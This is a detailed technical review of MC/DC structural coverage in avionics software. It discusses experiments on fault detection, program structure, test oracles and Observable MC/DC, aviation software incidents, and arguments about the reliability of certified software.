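MC/DC can also miss faults in how conditions combine, such as the exclusive "or" in the spoiler example. Kandl and Chandrashekar (2014) give another example in *Reasonability of MC/DC for safety-relevant software implemented in programming languages*. The program should compute "((A and B) or C) and D", but the programmer leaves out the outer brackets and gets "(A and B) or (C and D)". As a result, D can block only C, when it should be able to block the whole expression.

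Five tests achieve MC/DC on the correct version. The two that show the effect of D both have A false and C true, and the faulty version also behaves correctly in that case. None of the five has A and B true and D false, so the faulty version passes them all. If D were a switch for arming equipment, the faulty version could let the equipment operate with the switch off.

MC/DC guarantees very little about the parts of a program outside its decision logic. Kandl and Chandrashekar note that a single test can completely cover a complicated calculation without showing that the result is correct.

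### Weaker and stronger criteria

Many different sets of tests can satisfy the same criterion, and some find more faults than others. A regulator who requires a criterion cannot control which set a company uses, so the worst sets matter as well as the average. Kapoor and Bowen (2003), in *Experimental evaluation of the variation in effectiveness for DC, FPC and MC/DC*, analysed all the test sets that satisfied each criterion, whereas earlier researchers had sampled some at random. They studied four types of fault, using Boolean specifications from an earlier paper and others they generated randomly.

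They found MC/DC "more reliable and stable" than decision coverage and a third criterion called full predicate coverage. MC/DC also did better than a variant of decision coverage with a random element, which they included to check whether the size of the test sets accounted for the difference. This is some of the best evidence for MC/DC, because it bears on the question Chilenski had left open two years earlier. But it comes from testing expressions in isolation. In a whole program, a wrong decision may have no visible effect on the output, and many faults have nothing to do with decisions.

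Stronger criteria can outperform MC/DC. In *A comparison of MC/DC, MUMCUT and several other coverage criteria*, Yu and Lau (2006) found that MC/DC test sets were effective but could miss some faults that MUMCUT test sets almost always detected. MUMCUT guarantees the detection of certain faults in expressions that consist of alternatives joined by "or", where each alternative is a list of conditions joined by "and" and no condition is redundant.

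Testing every combination of conditions is a stronger criterion than MC/DC, but it requires more tests. Kandl and Chandrashekar argue that it requires far fewer extra tests in languages such as C, which stop evaluating an expression once its result is settled, because one test can then cover several combinations. For two conditions, testing every combination then takes three tests, the same as MC/DC. Across the five-condition expressions they analysed, it took about 36% more tests than MC/DC on average, and 116% more in the worst case.

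Kandl and Chandrashekar compared MC/DC with testing every combination of conditions, using a driver for a car microcontroller, a program of about 6,100 lines that ran as part of a larger package. Covering every combination required 1,499 test cases, about 5% more than the 1,424 for MC/DC. They then made 100 small changes to the program, and four of these produced errors that only the larger set of tests detected. They consider 4% a very high rate for safety-related software, and recommend testing all combinations when the language allows short-circuit evaluation and the expressions are short.

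Four faults in one program are too few to give a dependable rate, but the argument about the number of tests is harder to dismiss. More than nine in ten of the expressions in Chilenski's sample of Level A software had only one or two conditions. In a language like C, MC/DC would save no tests over trying all combinations on expressions of that size, but it would save an enormous number on the two expressions with 36 or more conditions. A standard could reasonably require all combinations for short expressions and MC/DC for long ones.

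These comparisons treat the form of each expression as fixed, but programmers can often write the same logic in several ways. In *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC*, Gay, Rajan and colleagues (2014) studied how much that choice matters.

### Coverage or just more tests?

A set of tests, or test suite, with higher coverage usually contains more tests, and more tests find more faults whatever the reason for writing them. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, tried to separate the effect of coverage from the effect of size. They took the developers' own tests for five open-source Java programs of about 80,000 to 724,000 lines. They drew 31,000 random suites from these tests, in fixed sizes from 3 to 3,000 tests. For each suite they measured three kinds of coverage and the share of mutants it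 caught.

They measured correlation with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. When they ignored suite size, the correlation between coverage and mutants caught was between 0.79 and 0.95. When they compared only suites of the same size, the correlation always fell, though by very different amounts. It dropped to almost zero for Joda Time, a date and time library, but remained between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents.

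The kind of coverage made hardly any difference. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that the MC/DC requirement in DO-178B "may increase expenses without necessarily increasing quality".

Inozemtseva and Holmes's results give an ordinary software company good reason not to assume that meeting a coverage target makes its tests effective. The results are much less informative about aviation. The strictest measure in the study, modified condition coverage, is similar but not identical to MC/DC. The developers' complete test suites achieved between 9% and 70% of it, and the random suites were only parts of these. Inozemtseva and Holmes acknowledge that some earlier studies found a relationship between coverage and effectiveness only at very high coverage, but reply that this would be of no use to most developers, who never reach that level. Level A projects have to reach it and explain whatever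 they fail to cover.

The similarity of the three measures' results is also unsurprising. If most decisions in these programs have a single condition, as in the aviation and satellite software, decision coverage and the stricter measure mostly count the same thing. The study didn't compare a suite that had achieved full decision coverage with one that had gone on to achieve full MC/DC, which is the difference between Level B and Level A.

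It is also unclear whether comparisons should hold the number of tests constant. A coverage requirement works largely by making people write tests they would otherwise have skipped, so the extra tests are part of its effect. Comparing suites of equal size shows whether coverage carries information beyond the number of tests, but not what would happen if a regulator dropped the requirement. On the other hand, if extra tests of any kind were just as good, a regulator could demand more tests instead of coverage, though a company could satisfy that rule with near-copies of the tests it already had.

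Gopinath and colleagues (2014), in *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers*, argued that developers usually want to judge the one test suite they have and seldom choose between many suites for the same program. They therefore compared suites across a large number of open-source projects. Coverage predicted how many mutants a suite caught, and statement coverage predicted it better than the more demanding measures they tried, which did not include MC/DC. Adding suite size did not improve the prediction. Inozemtseva and Holmes caution that this may be a statistical artefact, since size and coverage are so closely related that adding one to a model that already contains the other makes little difference.

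The two teams disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Inozemtseva and Holmes still regard low coverage as a sign that tests may be inadequate, and eight of the twelve earlier studies they reviewed had found some link between coverage and fault finding that did not depend on the size of the test suite.

They also suggested that developers might judge tests by the share of mutants they catch instead of by coverage. A mutation analysis researcher, worried by the online discussion of this idea, responded in *Should We Use Mutation Score Instead of Coverage for Measuring Test Suite* (2015). Their study could not have shown that mutants are the better guide, because it used mutants to define effectiveness. They also discarded up to 35% of a program's mutants, assuming that any mutant the developers' full test suite missed behaved exactly like the original program. Some of those mutants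 may have been real faults that the tests were too weak to find.

Chen, Gopinath, Holmes and colleagues (2020) compared coverage-based, mutation-based and random testing. They also proposed a method called probabilistic coupling, which estimates how likely tests that meet a given set of goals are to detect a particular fault. This estimate is closer to what a regulator needs to know than a correlation across thousands of random test suites, but the method would still need realistic faults from aircraft software.

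### From faults to failures

Finding more faults makes software safer only if some of those faults would have done harm. How much a fault matters depends on how often flight conditions trigger it and what the aircraft does then. Experiments with mutants give every fault the same weight. With that weighting, a harmless problem and a wrong model of the satellite's inertia in the HETE-2 study would each count as one fault.

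Seeded faults also poorly represent the faults that MC/DC tests need to find in practice. By the time a Level A team measures coverage, reviewers have read the code and testers have run it against its requirements. They will have caught many of the simple slips that mutants imitate. A test set that detects 94% of mutants might detect a much smaller share of the remaining faults, or almost no faults might remain.

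Working out how much safety MC/DC adds at Level A requires knowing how many faults remain after a team has achieved decision coverage, what share of them MC/DC then exposes, and how often the faults it misses would cause a dangerous failure in flight. The experiments provide rough estimates of the share exposed, mostly for artificial faults in small programs and single expressions. Estimating the other two quantities requires records of real projects and of aircraft in service.

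## How program structure and automatic test generation change what coverage shows

Two programs can behave identically on every input and still need different tests to achieve MC/DC, because the criterion applies to each decision as written, and programmers can write the same logic in many ways.

The spoiler decision, "A and (B or C)", needs four tests. A programmer could instead work out part of the answer first and store it in a variable, x:

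- x := B or C
- raise spoilers := A and x

The program still does exactly the same thing, but three tests are now enough:

| Test (A, B, C) | x, if x is "B or C" | Spoilers go up? | Spoilers go up if x is just "C"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTF | True | False | False |
| TFF | False | False | False |
| TFT | True | True | True |

These tests evaluate "B or C" with only B true, with neither true and with only C true. They evaluate "A and x" with only x true, with only A true and with both true. MC/DC requires nothing more for either expression.

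If a mutant replaces "B or C" with "C", the program ignores the left landing gear, but all three tests still pass (last column). The four tests for the original decision catch the fault because they include TTF, where the spoilers should go up but don't.

The three tests miss the fault because of masking. B is true only in FTF, where the fault changes x, but A is false, so the spoilers stay down whatever x is. When all the logic is in one expression, FTF does not count towards MC/DC for B, and the tester has to add a test in which B affects the outcome. B only has to affect x if the logic is split into two expressions.

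On a real project, the tool measures coverage on the faulty code, where B would no longer appear, and MC/DC wouldn't require TTF in either version. *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on MC/DC Test Adequacy Coverage* (Rajan, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2008) gives an example that avoids this problem. Applied to the spoilers, suppose the requirement calls for weight on both landing gears, but the programmer types "or" instead of "and". The tests FTF, FFT, TFF and TTT achieve MC/DC on the faulty code in its split form, and all four pass. If the same mistake were in a single expression, MC/DC would require TTF, which fails.

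Some ways of splitting a decision are harmless. If the programmer nests "if B or C" inside "if A", the program evaluates "B or C" only when A is true, so MC/DC still requires the test TTF. Problems arise when the program stores an intermediate result that later code can hide.

The literal reading of DO-178B counts "x := B or C" as a decision, but this helps only a little because testers don't have to show that x made a difference. Some of the many single-condition expressions in Level A software may be fragments of more complicated logic, so their large share is less reassuring than it looks.

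### How large the effect is in avionics software

Researchers at the University of Minnesota and the avionics manufacturer Rockwell Collins measured the effect on software from aircraft flight guidance systems and a cockpit display manager. Flight guidance systems work out the pitch and roll commands that bring an aircraft to its intended speed, altitude and position. The display manager decides what appears on each cockpit screen and moves important information elsewhere if a screen fails.

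Engineers had designed this software in Simulink, a tool for drawing programs as block diagrams. The researchers automatically translated each design into two equivalent programs. Like the split spoiler program, the *non-inlined* version kept the diagram's many intermediate results. The *inlined* version substituted most of them back into larger expressions.

Rajan and colleagues took tests that achieved the maximum possible MC/DC on the non-inlined versions of six systems and ran them on the inlined versions. The tests achieved an average of 70.5% of the coverage possible on the inlined versions, and 13.6% for one part of the display manager. Two toy examples showed almost no drop because their decisions were simple.

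The non-inlined versions could also hide useless code. In one flight guidance model, tests could achieve 91.2% of MC/DC on the non-inlined version but only 41.9% on the inlined one, because many of the model's conditions could affect an intermediate result but never the final one. This weakens one of the main arguments for measuring coverage, that it exposes code that shouldn't be there.

Lower coverage matters only if the tests also find fewer faults. In *On MC/DC and implementation structure*, Heimdahl, Whalen and Rajan (2008) reported that tests for the inlined versions of five systems found between 10% and 5,940% more faults than tests for the non-inlined versions. The 5,940% figure is possible only if the tests for the non-inlined version found less than 2% of the faults, so it mostly reflects how badly those tests did.

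Gay and colleagues later ran a larger experiment on four of the systems. They made every mutant that their chosen types of fault allowed, and used a *model checker*, a tool that searches the states a system can reach, to remove mutants that could never cause a visible failure. They used between 912 and 8,145 mutants of each system and built 100 test suites for each version. The clearest comparison runs both kinds of suite on the same non-inlined program and checks only the program's outputs:

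| System | Tests needed for non-inlined version | Tests needed for inlined version | Faults found by non-inlined suites | Faults found by inlined suites cut to the same size | Faults found by full inlined suites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display manager, part 1 | 27 | 450 | 1.5% | 25.0% | 75.5% |
| Display manager, part 2 | 69 | 250 | 85.0% | 88.3% | 90.5% |
| Vertical guidance | 68 | 334 | 51.2% | 74.4% | 90.2% |
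| Lateral guidance | 28 | 63 | 61.0% | 72.2% | 82.6% |

All of these suites, except perhaps the reduced ones, achieve full or nearly full MC/DC. A regulator who saw only the coverage figure couldn't tell a suite that finds 1.5% of the faults from one that finds 75.5%.

Suite size explains part of the difference, but the inlined suites usually found considerably more faults even with the same number of tests. MC/DC on a large expression requires particular combinations of inputs, and those combinations are also good at revealing faults.

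The first part of the display manager also shows how much the last few percent of coverage can matter. The suites of 27 tests drawn from the inlined version achieved 97% of the MC/DC possible on that version and found a quarter of the faults. The full suites typically had 450 tests and found three quarters. This supports DO-178B's requirement to explain every gap in coverage, although running over 400 more tests would probably have found more faults anyway.

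The size of these effects depends on how the researchers produced their tests. They gave the model checker the claim that a particular coverage goal could not be met, and it generated a sequence of inputs that met the goal. Such sequences tend to be as short and simple as possible. Gay and colleagues accept that this is close to a worst case for MC/DC. A person testing the spoilers would probably try a normal landing whether or not the coverage tool required one.

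They also argue that companies have a financial incentive to "cheat", because the inlined versions needed between 2 and 17 times as many tests. The experiments show how many tests a company could avoid by splitting up its logic, but not how often companies split it for that reason. Programmers also store intermediate results to make a program easier to read or to avoid repeating a calculation. Gay and colleagues recommend measuring MC/DC on an inlined version, however the finished program is structured.

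The same problem arises if a company measures coverage on a Simulink diagram instead of the code. Each "and" or "or" block then counts as a separate decision, which results in the weakest form of MC/DC.

### Which results the tests check

Masking hides a fault only if nobody checks the intermediate results. In the split spoiler program, FTF would have caught the missing landing gear if the tester had checked x as well as the spoilers. The *test oracle* is whatever determines whether a test has passed, including the choice of variables to check.

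Gay and colleagues compared an oracle that checked only the outputs with one that checked every variable in the program. For the non-inlined version of the first part of the display manager, checking every variable raised the share of faults found from 1.5% to 72.3% with the same tests. For the other three systems, the share rose to between 92% and 95%. The tests had been triggering most of the faults, but the errors weren't reaching the outputs.

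Checking every variable is rarely practical. That part of the display manager has 7 outputs but 576 variables, and someone would have to work out the correct value of each variable at every step of every test. On the aircraft's onboard computer, testers may not be able to see them all.

Short tests cause a similar problem. Control software usually runs in a loop, reading its inputs and updating its outputs many times a second, and it often stores a value in one cycle for use in the next. A test that lasts one cycle can cover a faulty expression and finish before the wrong value has any effect.

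Heimdahl (2015) concluded in *Assessing Testing Evidence* that there was still no good way to judge whether testing is adequate, because its effectiveness depends on how the program, specification, tests and oracle interact. In another talk, Heimdahl (2015) warned that uncontrolled factors threaten the validity of testing experiments. Many comparisons of coverage criteria use one version of each program and one oracle, and a different version or oracle could change the result.

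### Coverage as a target and as a check

When a tool can generate tests that achieve MC/DC, a developer could rely on those tests alone. In *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*, Gay, Staats and colleagues (2015) studied how well such tests find faults. They used the same four avionics systems, a NASA model of the space shuttle docking with the International Space Station, and two parts of an infusion pump, a device that delivers drugs to patients. They tested 250 mutants of each.

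Some of their suites used coverage as a target: a model checker generated tests specifically to achieve it. Others used coverage as a check: the researchers started with 1,000 random tests and kept only those that added coverage. They compared each suite with purely random tests of the same total length. These are the results for MC/DC when the oracle checked only outputs:

| System | Generated for MC/DC | Random tests of equal length | Random tests selected for MC/DC | Random tests of equal length |
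|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display manager, part 1 | 18.6% | 36.0% | 34.7% | 34.3% |
| Display manager, part 2 | 79.8% | 86.0% | 90.9% | 88.1% |
| Vertical guidance | 59.3% | 78.2% | 81.9% | 76.6% |
| Lateral guidance | 79.8% | 93.4% | 89.7% | 87.7% |
| Shuttle docking | 23.3% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Infusion pump, dosing | 31.6% | 11.3% | 6.9% | 7.3% |
| Infusion pump, alarms | 40.5% | 14.6% | 15.0% | 14.6% |

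On all four avionics systems, the tests generated for MC/DC found fewer faults than the same amount of random testing. The generated tests tended to be short and to leave most inputs at zero or false, because that was enough to achieve coverage. The random tests varied every input and ran for up to ten steps, which gave the faults more chances to affect an output.

Random testing did very badly on the other three systems, where much of the behaviour appears only after a specific sequence of inputs. It met fewer than half of the MC/DC obligations for the docking system. The generated tests were much better there, but still found fewer than half of the faults.

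Using coverage as a check improved random testing by up to about five percentage points on the avionics systems. It made almost no difference on the others, where the random tests never came close to full coverage.

The same experiment allows a rough comparison between MC/DC, the criterion for Level A, and decision coverage, the criterion for Level B. On the avionics systems, random tests selected for MC/DC found between 1 and 20 percentage points more faults than those selected for decision coverage. But purely random suites of matching length improved by almost the same amounts. MC/DC therefore found more faults here mainly because it required more testing, which gives little support to the idea that it selects especially good tests.

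The infusion pump software also had an earlier version with ten real faults. Many of these were omissions, which coverage can't be expected to reveal. For instance, the pump had no way to handle simultaneous requests to start and cancel an infusion.

In the dosing software, which had seven of the faults, only 1.8% of the tests generated for MC/DC failed, compared with 27.3% of the random tests. When the oracle checked every variable, 46.0% of the generated tests failed, compared with 34.4% of the random tests. The generated tests had apparently reached the faults but ended before the faults could affect the outputs. The researchers counted failing tests because they couldn't tell which fault had caused each failure. One failing test is enough to alert a team, so these figures don't show which suite would have revealed more of the faults.

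It's unclear how far these results apply to other ways of generating tests, such as asking a language model to write tests until coverage is complete. A tool that produced longer and more varied tests might avoid some of the problems.

### The defence that tests should come from requirements

A defender of DO-178B can reply that generating tests from the code departs from the standard, so the poor performance of such tests isn't evidence against it.

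This reply is valid but incomplete. The experiments on the avionics systems support using coverage as a check, not a target. Testing against low-level requirements can also reduce masking. If one of those requirements defines x as "B or C", a test of it should check x itself, and FTF would then reveal the missing landing gear.

Gay and colleagues agree that coverage works best when applied after the tests exist, but they say that keeping to this order depends on the tester's honesty. They think some people will inevitably generate tests to save money. Once a generated test is linked to a requirement, a reviewer may find it hard to tell where the test came from. Ordinary software practice does not strictly follow this order either. The textbook chapter *Structural Testing* treats unmet coverage goals as a guide to choosing further tests, which DO-178B permits only if those tests come from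 the requirements.

The experiments may even understate the risk of working from the code, because the researchers judged every result against a correct version of the program. A real project has no such version, so testers who trust the code's output may accept wrong results as correct.

The reply is much weaker against the problem of program structure, because splitting a decision makes coverage a worse check even on tests written in good faith from the requirements. Suppose a team writing such tests for the spoilers forgets the case where only the left landing gear senses weight. Coverage analysis reveals the gap if the code contains the whole decision in one expression. But if the code computes x first, the tests can achieve full MC/DC without that case, and the team has no reason to look further. How often this happens on real projects is unknown, since these experiments used tests from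 model checkers and random generators.

### Observable MC/DC

*Observable Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Whalen, Gay and colleagues, 2013) proposes a criterion that deals with masking directly. While MC/DC requires each condition to affect its own decision, Observable MC/DC requires it to affect something the test oracle checks, usually a program output.

Write P(t) for the checked results when program P runs test t. Write P[c = true](t) for the results if someone forces condition c to be true at one place in the program and leaves everything else alone. For every condition c, the suite must contain:

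- a test t for which P(t) ≠ P[c = true](t)
- a test t for which P(t) ≠ P[c = false](t)

In the split spoiler program, TFF satisfies the first requirement for B, because forcing B to be true would raise the spoilers. None of the three tests satisfies the second, because B is true only in FTF, and forcing it to be false there changes x but leaves the spoilers down. The tester therefore has to add TTF, as for the original decision.

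Applying this definition literally would require running a modified program for every condition. Whalen and colleagues instead attach a tag to each condition and follow it through the program to see whether it reaches an output. This approximation can overstate coverage. If both branches of an "if" set the output to zero, the tag reaches the output even though the condition does not affect it.

They tried the criterion on the four avionics systems and a teaching model of a microwave oven. With an oracle that checked only outputs, MC/DC tests for the non-inlined versions found between 3% and 77% of the mutants, while observable MC/DC tests found between 91% and 98%. Inlining raised the MC/DC figures by 14 to 79 percentage points but changed the observable MC/DC figures by no more than 3. When the oracle checked every variable, the advantage of observable MC/DC was smaller, between 1 and 14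 points.

The 3% figure is for the first part of the display manager. The other two experiments used different mutants and test suites and gave 1.5% and 18.6% for the same part, so the general pattern is more trustworthy than any single figure.

Observable MC/DC often needs more tests. The non-inlined version of that system needed 236 tests, compared with 26 for MC/DC. But on the inlined version, Whalen and colleagues found 88% of the faults with 244 observable MC/DC tests and 82% with 450 MC/DC tests, so the improvement doesn't come only from having more tests.

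A bigger problem is that some of the criterion's requirements are impossible to meet, because no input can make the condition affect an output. In the non-inlined microwave program, 147 of 472 requirements were impossible to meet, compared with 5 for MC/DC. A model checker can prove this, but a Level A team without one would have to justify each gap in some other way, which is already difficult for MC/DC.

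Gay and colleagues generated tests for observable MC/DC, which found at least as many mutants as random tests of equal length in all seven systems. In the docking and infusion pump software, however, they found only 27% to 58% of the mutants when the oracle checked only outputs. When the tests were run on the pump's alarm software with its real faults, 40% of the observable MC/DC tests failed, exposing a fault, compared with 94% of the random tests. The difference arose mostly because the random tests kept triggering one fault that occurs at start-up. The researchers who devised observable MC/DC also ran both evaluations, largely on the same systems, so a regulator considering the criterion would want results from other teams and other kinds of software.

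## Whether stricter software levels lead to fewer failures

Regulators' target rate for catastrophic failure conditions is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, a hundred times lower than the 10⁻⁷ for hazardous ones. But a company that moves its software from Level B to Level A has to provide more evidence that the software is correct, not show that it will fail a hundred times less often. Safety assessors can't use software levels the way they use hardware failure rates, according to a passage of DO-178C quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022).

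Extra tests can lower the failure rate by exposing faults for the developers to fix, but not necessarily by much. If flight conditions trigger one fault once every thousand hours and each of nine others once every billion hours, fixing the nine makes almost no difference to the failure rate.

### Where the target rates come from

The basic rule limits the likelihood of failures in words rather than numbers. A catastrophic failure condition must be so unlikely that nobody expects it to happen during the entire operational life of all aeroplanes of one type. A hazardous one may happen a few times in that period.

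Rushby describes two ways to get from these words to 10⁻⁹. The first starts with a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10⁷ hours in total. It assumes that each aircraft has ten systems with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions apiece. For none of these 100 conditions to occur in 10⁷ hours, each can have a rate of about 10⁻⁹ per hour. The second starts with the accident record of the generation of aircraft before software became important, which had about one serious accident per million hours. System failures caused about a tenth of these accidents, a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, and dividing that rate among 100 conditions again gives 10⁻⁹.

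Both calculations assume the number of failure conditions, and the first also assumes a small fleet. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) reports that the Airbus A320 series had already made over 62 million flights. Even if each flight had lasted only an hour, 100 failure conditions at exactly 10⁻⁹ per flight hour would have led to about six catastrophes. Regulators have kept the 10⁻⁹ figure as an aid to engineering judgement, so it is best to treat it as a convention.

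### The argument from the safety record

Defenders of DO-178B can point out that airliners rely on a lot of software, which hardly ever causes a crash. Holloway argued in 2012 that after about two decades of DO-178B, nobody had attributed a fatal commercial aircraft accident to a software error. Software had also prevented accidents. According to Rushby, half of all aviation fatalities used to happen when crews flew properly working aircraft into the ground or a mountain. A warning system that depends on software has nearly eliminated such accidents.

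Daniels and Tudor extend the argument to 2022, when 27,012 commercial jets were in service. They conclude from nearly 30 years of experience that DO-178B's objectives are sufficient for the software side of certification.

The record is good evidence that DO-178B is not seriously inadequate, since with so much flying, bad software would have caused many crashes by now. It is much weaker evidence that DO-178B is the reason for that safety. After a 2014 workshop on how to assess such standards, Holloway and a NASA colleague, Graydon, called the argument from history "unconvincing" in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*.

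Their first objection is that following the standard may not be what makes the software safe. Careful developers might follow it but write equally safe software without it. Rushby lists other possible causes of safe software. Only a few companies build aircraft systems, and most have long experience. Manufacturers such as Boeing and Airbus have worked closely with their suppliers. Aircraft designs change slowly, and the industry learns from its accidents. In 2011, Rushby was worried that outsourcing was eroding some of these advantages.

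Graydon and Holloway also doubt that anyone has established the correlation. Many systems have not been in use long enough to reveal very rare failures. Companies have worked under different editions of the standards, and there are anecdotes about lenient assessors. The A320 entered service in 1988, four years before DO-178B introduced MC/DC, and the A330 first flew a month before DO-178B came out. Many of the safe hours on record therefore come from aircraft whose original software did not have to meet MC/DC. A standard that worked for older systems may also work less well for more complex and connected ones.

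The record is even less informative about differences between the levels. A failure of Level B software should not normally cause a crash, because the safety assessors would otherwise have assigned the software to Level A. The absence of crashes is therefore weak evidence of how often Level B software fails. A proper comparison would need the number of failures per hour at each level. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, reports that there is no public evidence of the defect rate at Level A, let alone of any difference between the levels.

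### What went wrong in the accidents and incidents

Software has contributed to fatal accidents. Whether it caused them depends on whether a program that correctly implements wrong requirements counts as having a software error. Defenders of DO-178B usually say it does not, because the guidance takes the safety requirements as given. Daniels and Tudor therefore make a narrower claim than Holloway did. They say that no aircraft has been destroyed in passenger service because software developed to DO-178B failed to implement its requirements correctly.

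They describe an A320 that ran off the end of the runway at Warsaw in 1993. Its spoilers and thrust reversers, which help slow an aircraft, deployed late because the requirements allowed them to deploy only when both main landing gears sensed weight. That requirement was closer to "A and B and C" than to the "A and (B or C)" of the spoiler example, in which weight on one side is enough.

MC/DC tests for "A and B and C" have to include a landing with weight on only one side, as at Warsaw. The spoilers would stay down in that test, as required, and the test would pass. An engineer looking at the result might have wondered whether the requirement was sensible, but MC/DC does not require engineers to check that.

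A similar problem contributed to another fatal A320 overrun, at São Paulo in 2007. The requirement was that both thrust levers be at idle or reverse, but the pilot had put only one in reverse, knowing that the other engine's reverser was out of use.

The two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The aircraft's Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System was software that could push the nose down. According to Daniels and Tudor, it implemented its requirements correctly, but those requirements led it to apply full nose-down trim after the failure of a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. No coverage criterion could have exposed this, because the dangerous behaviour would have passed a requirements-based test, but a safety analysis of the effects of a sensor failure could have.

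Other flaws injured people or alarmed crews without destroying an aircraft. In August 2005, the crew of a Boeing 777 climbing away from Perth received a low airspeed warning and false instrument readings, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) report *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, Western Australia* (2007). The pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally. The software in the unit that supplies air and motion data had used readings from an accelerometer known to be faulty. Johnson and Holloway, who analysed the software's role in the incident, note that the flaw was in the original version and that testing and certification had missed it.

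Stricter coverage would have been more likely to help in this case than in the others. If the program contained a faulty check on the accelerometer, a test required by MC/DC might have exposed it. If the programmers left the check out, coverage couldn't have revealed the omission, and the team would have needed a test in which one sensor failed after another.

In October 2008, an Airbus A330 pitched down sharply over Western Australia, injuring at least 119 people, 12 of them seriously. The flight control computers had received false data spikes from one of three sensor units. According to the ATSB's *In-flight upset*, the algorithm for handling such data was generally very effective, but it could not manage several spikes 1.2 seconds apart. This was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. Airbus redesigned the algorithm so that bad data from one unit could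 no longer affect it (ATSB, 2011).

MC/DC was unlikely to expose this flaw, because it has no rule about the time between events. Testers could make every condition true and false, and show that each one independently affected the decision's outcome, without sending two spikes at that interval.

The most recent case led to one of the largest recalls in aviation. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air suddenly pitched down and lost about 100 feet. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries, according to preliminary findings by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reproduced in NTSB Reports' *October 30, 2025 · Airbus A320-232 · N605JB* (2025). The autopilot stayed on and corrected the movement after four or five seconds.

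Airbus found that one of the aircraft's flight control computers, the elevator aileron computer, was vulnerable to solar radiation when it ran software version L104. According to EASA, a software update had introduced this vulnerability. On 28 November 2025, EASA and the FAA ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight, though they allowed a few flights without passengers to reach a repair site. The Belgian solar research centre SIDC reports in *Single Event Upset* that the recall covered around 6,000 aircraft.

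In July 2026, EASA replaced its order with *AD 2026-0134*, which also allows airlines to fit other approved versions of the computer. According to the directive, the flaw could, in the worst case, cause an elevator movement that loads the aircraft's structure beyond its strength.

Engineers have long known that a high-energy particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory or processor, changing a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. Daniels (2026) explains the usual defences in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* Several computers can do the same calculation and outvote one that goes wrong, and the software can keep three copies of important data. Daniels suspects that the update added a function that the other computers didn't cross-check and the software didn't protect enough, but says this is a guess. The NTSB was still investigating in May 2026.

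If Daniels is right, MC/DC would probably not have helped, because coverage can't reveal missing protection. Tests on a properly working computer also don't corrupt its memory, so engineers would have had to ask what happens if a particular value changes by itself, and then inject that fault deliberately.

### How many flight hours would be enough

If a program fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). When λ is 3/t, this probability is e⁻³, or about 5%. So after t hours without a failure, an analyst can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 3/t.

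Showing a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour in this way takes about 3 billion hours without a failure. One aircraft would have to fly continuously for over 340,000 years. The 27,012 jets in service in 2022 would need 37 years if each flew 3,000 hours a year and they all ran the same program. IEC 61508, the general industrial safety standard, has the same figure of 3 billion hours in an annex on existing software, and 4.6 billion for 99% confidence.

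The A330 incident illustrates how well a real fleet's record can measure failure rates. One upset in 28 million hours suggests a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, with a 95% upper bound of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷. The estimate is within the target for hazardous failures, but the upper bound is not. If the upset were classed as catastrophic, the estimated rate would be 36 times the target.

Daniels and Tudor think that even these calculations give too much credit to experience. Their example is a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started running on 1 March 2016, it would complete 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020. The formula would then support a rate below about one failure in 11,700 hours, but the program would be certain to fail the next day. The formula also applies only if the software and its use stay the same. If developers change the program, they have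 to restart the count of hours unless they can justify keeping the earlier ones.

These objections are also a problem for Daniels and Tudor's own defence of DO-178B, which relies on nearly 30 years of service experience. They could fairly reply that they are judging a development process and not the reliability of one program, but a process can also be used in conditions that its past success didn't cover. The A320 computer had been in service for years when a new version of its software introduced the vulnerability.

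### From correctness to a failure rate

The idea of perfect software, which never suffers a safety failure, offers a way to connect correctness with failure rates. If people can agree on upper limits for the chance that a program is imperfect and for the chance that an imperfect program fails, they get Rushby's bound:

P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure | imperfect)

Industries rely on different factors. Nuclear regulators assume that the software of a protection system is imperfect, so they set the first factor to 1 and ask for enough random testing to show that the second is below about 10⁻³. If they accepted that good development practices made the chance of imperfection less than one in ten, testing would only have to show 10⁻², which takes far fewer tests. Aviation assumes that imperfect software will fail, so it sets the second factor to 1 and relies entirely on the software being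 perfect.

If the safety record really did establish a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ for Level A software, the probability of imperfection would also have to be about 10⁻⁹. Rushby doesn't believe this, and suggests more modest numbers:

| Quantity | Rushby's value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of recent software | 10⁻⁷ per hour, or worse | A rough estimate, because software had contributed to one accident and several incidents after far fewer than 10⁹ hours |
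| P(failure, given that it is imperfect) | 10⁻³ | A guess at what the extensive testing of whole systems and aircraft establishes, for which DO-178B gives no credit |
| P(imperfect) | 10⁻⁴ | The first value divided by the second |

The 10⁻⁴ is therefore calculated from an estimate and a guess, and nobody has measured it. If testing established only 10⁻² for the second factor, the probability of imperfection would be ten times lower, at 10⁻⁵, so weaker testing would make DO-178B look better. Rushby also admits to simplifying, since the formula is for the probability of failing when called upon and applying it to hourly rates takes more care.

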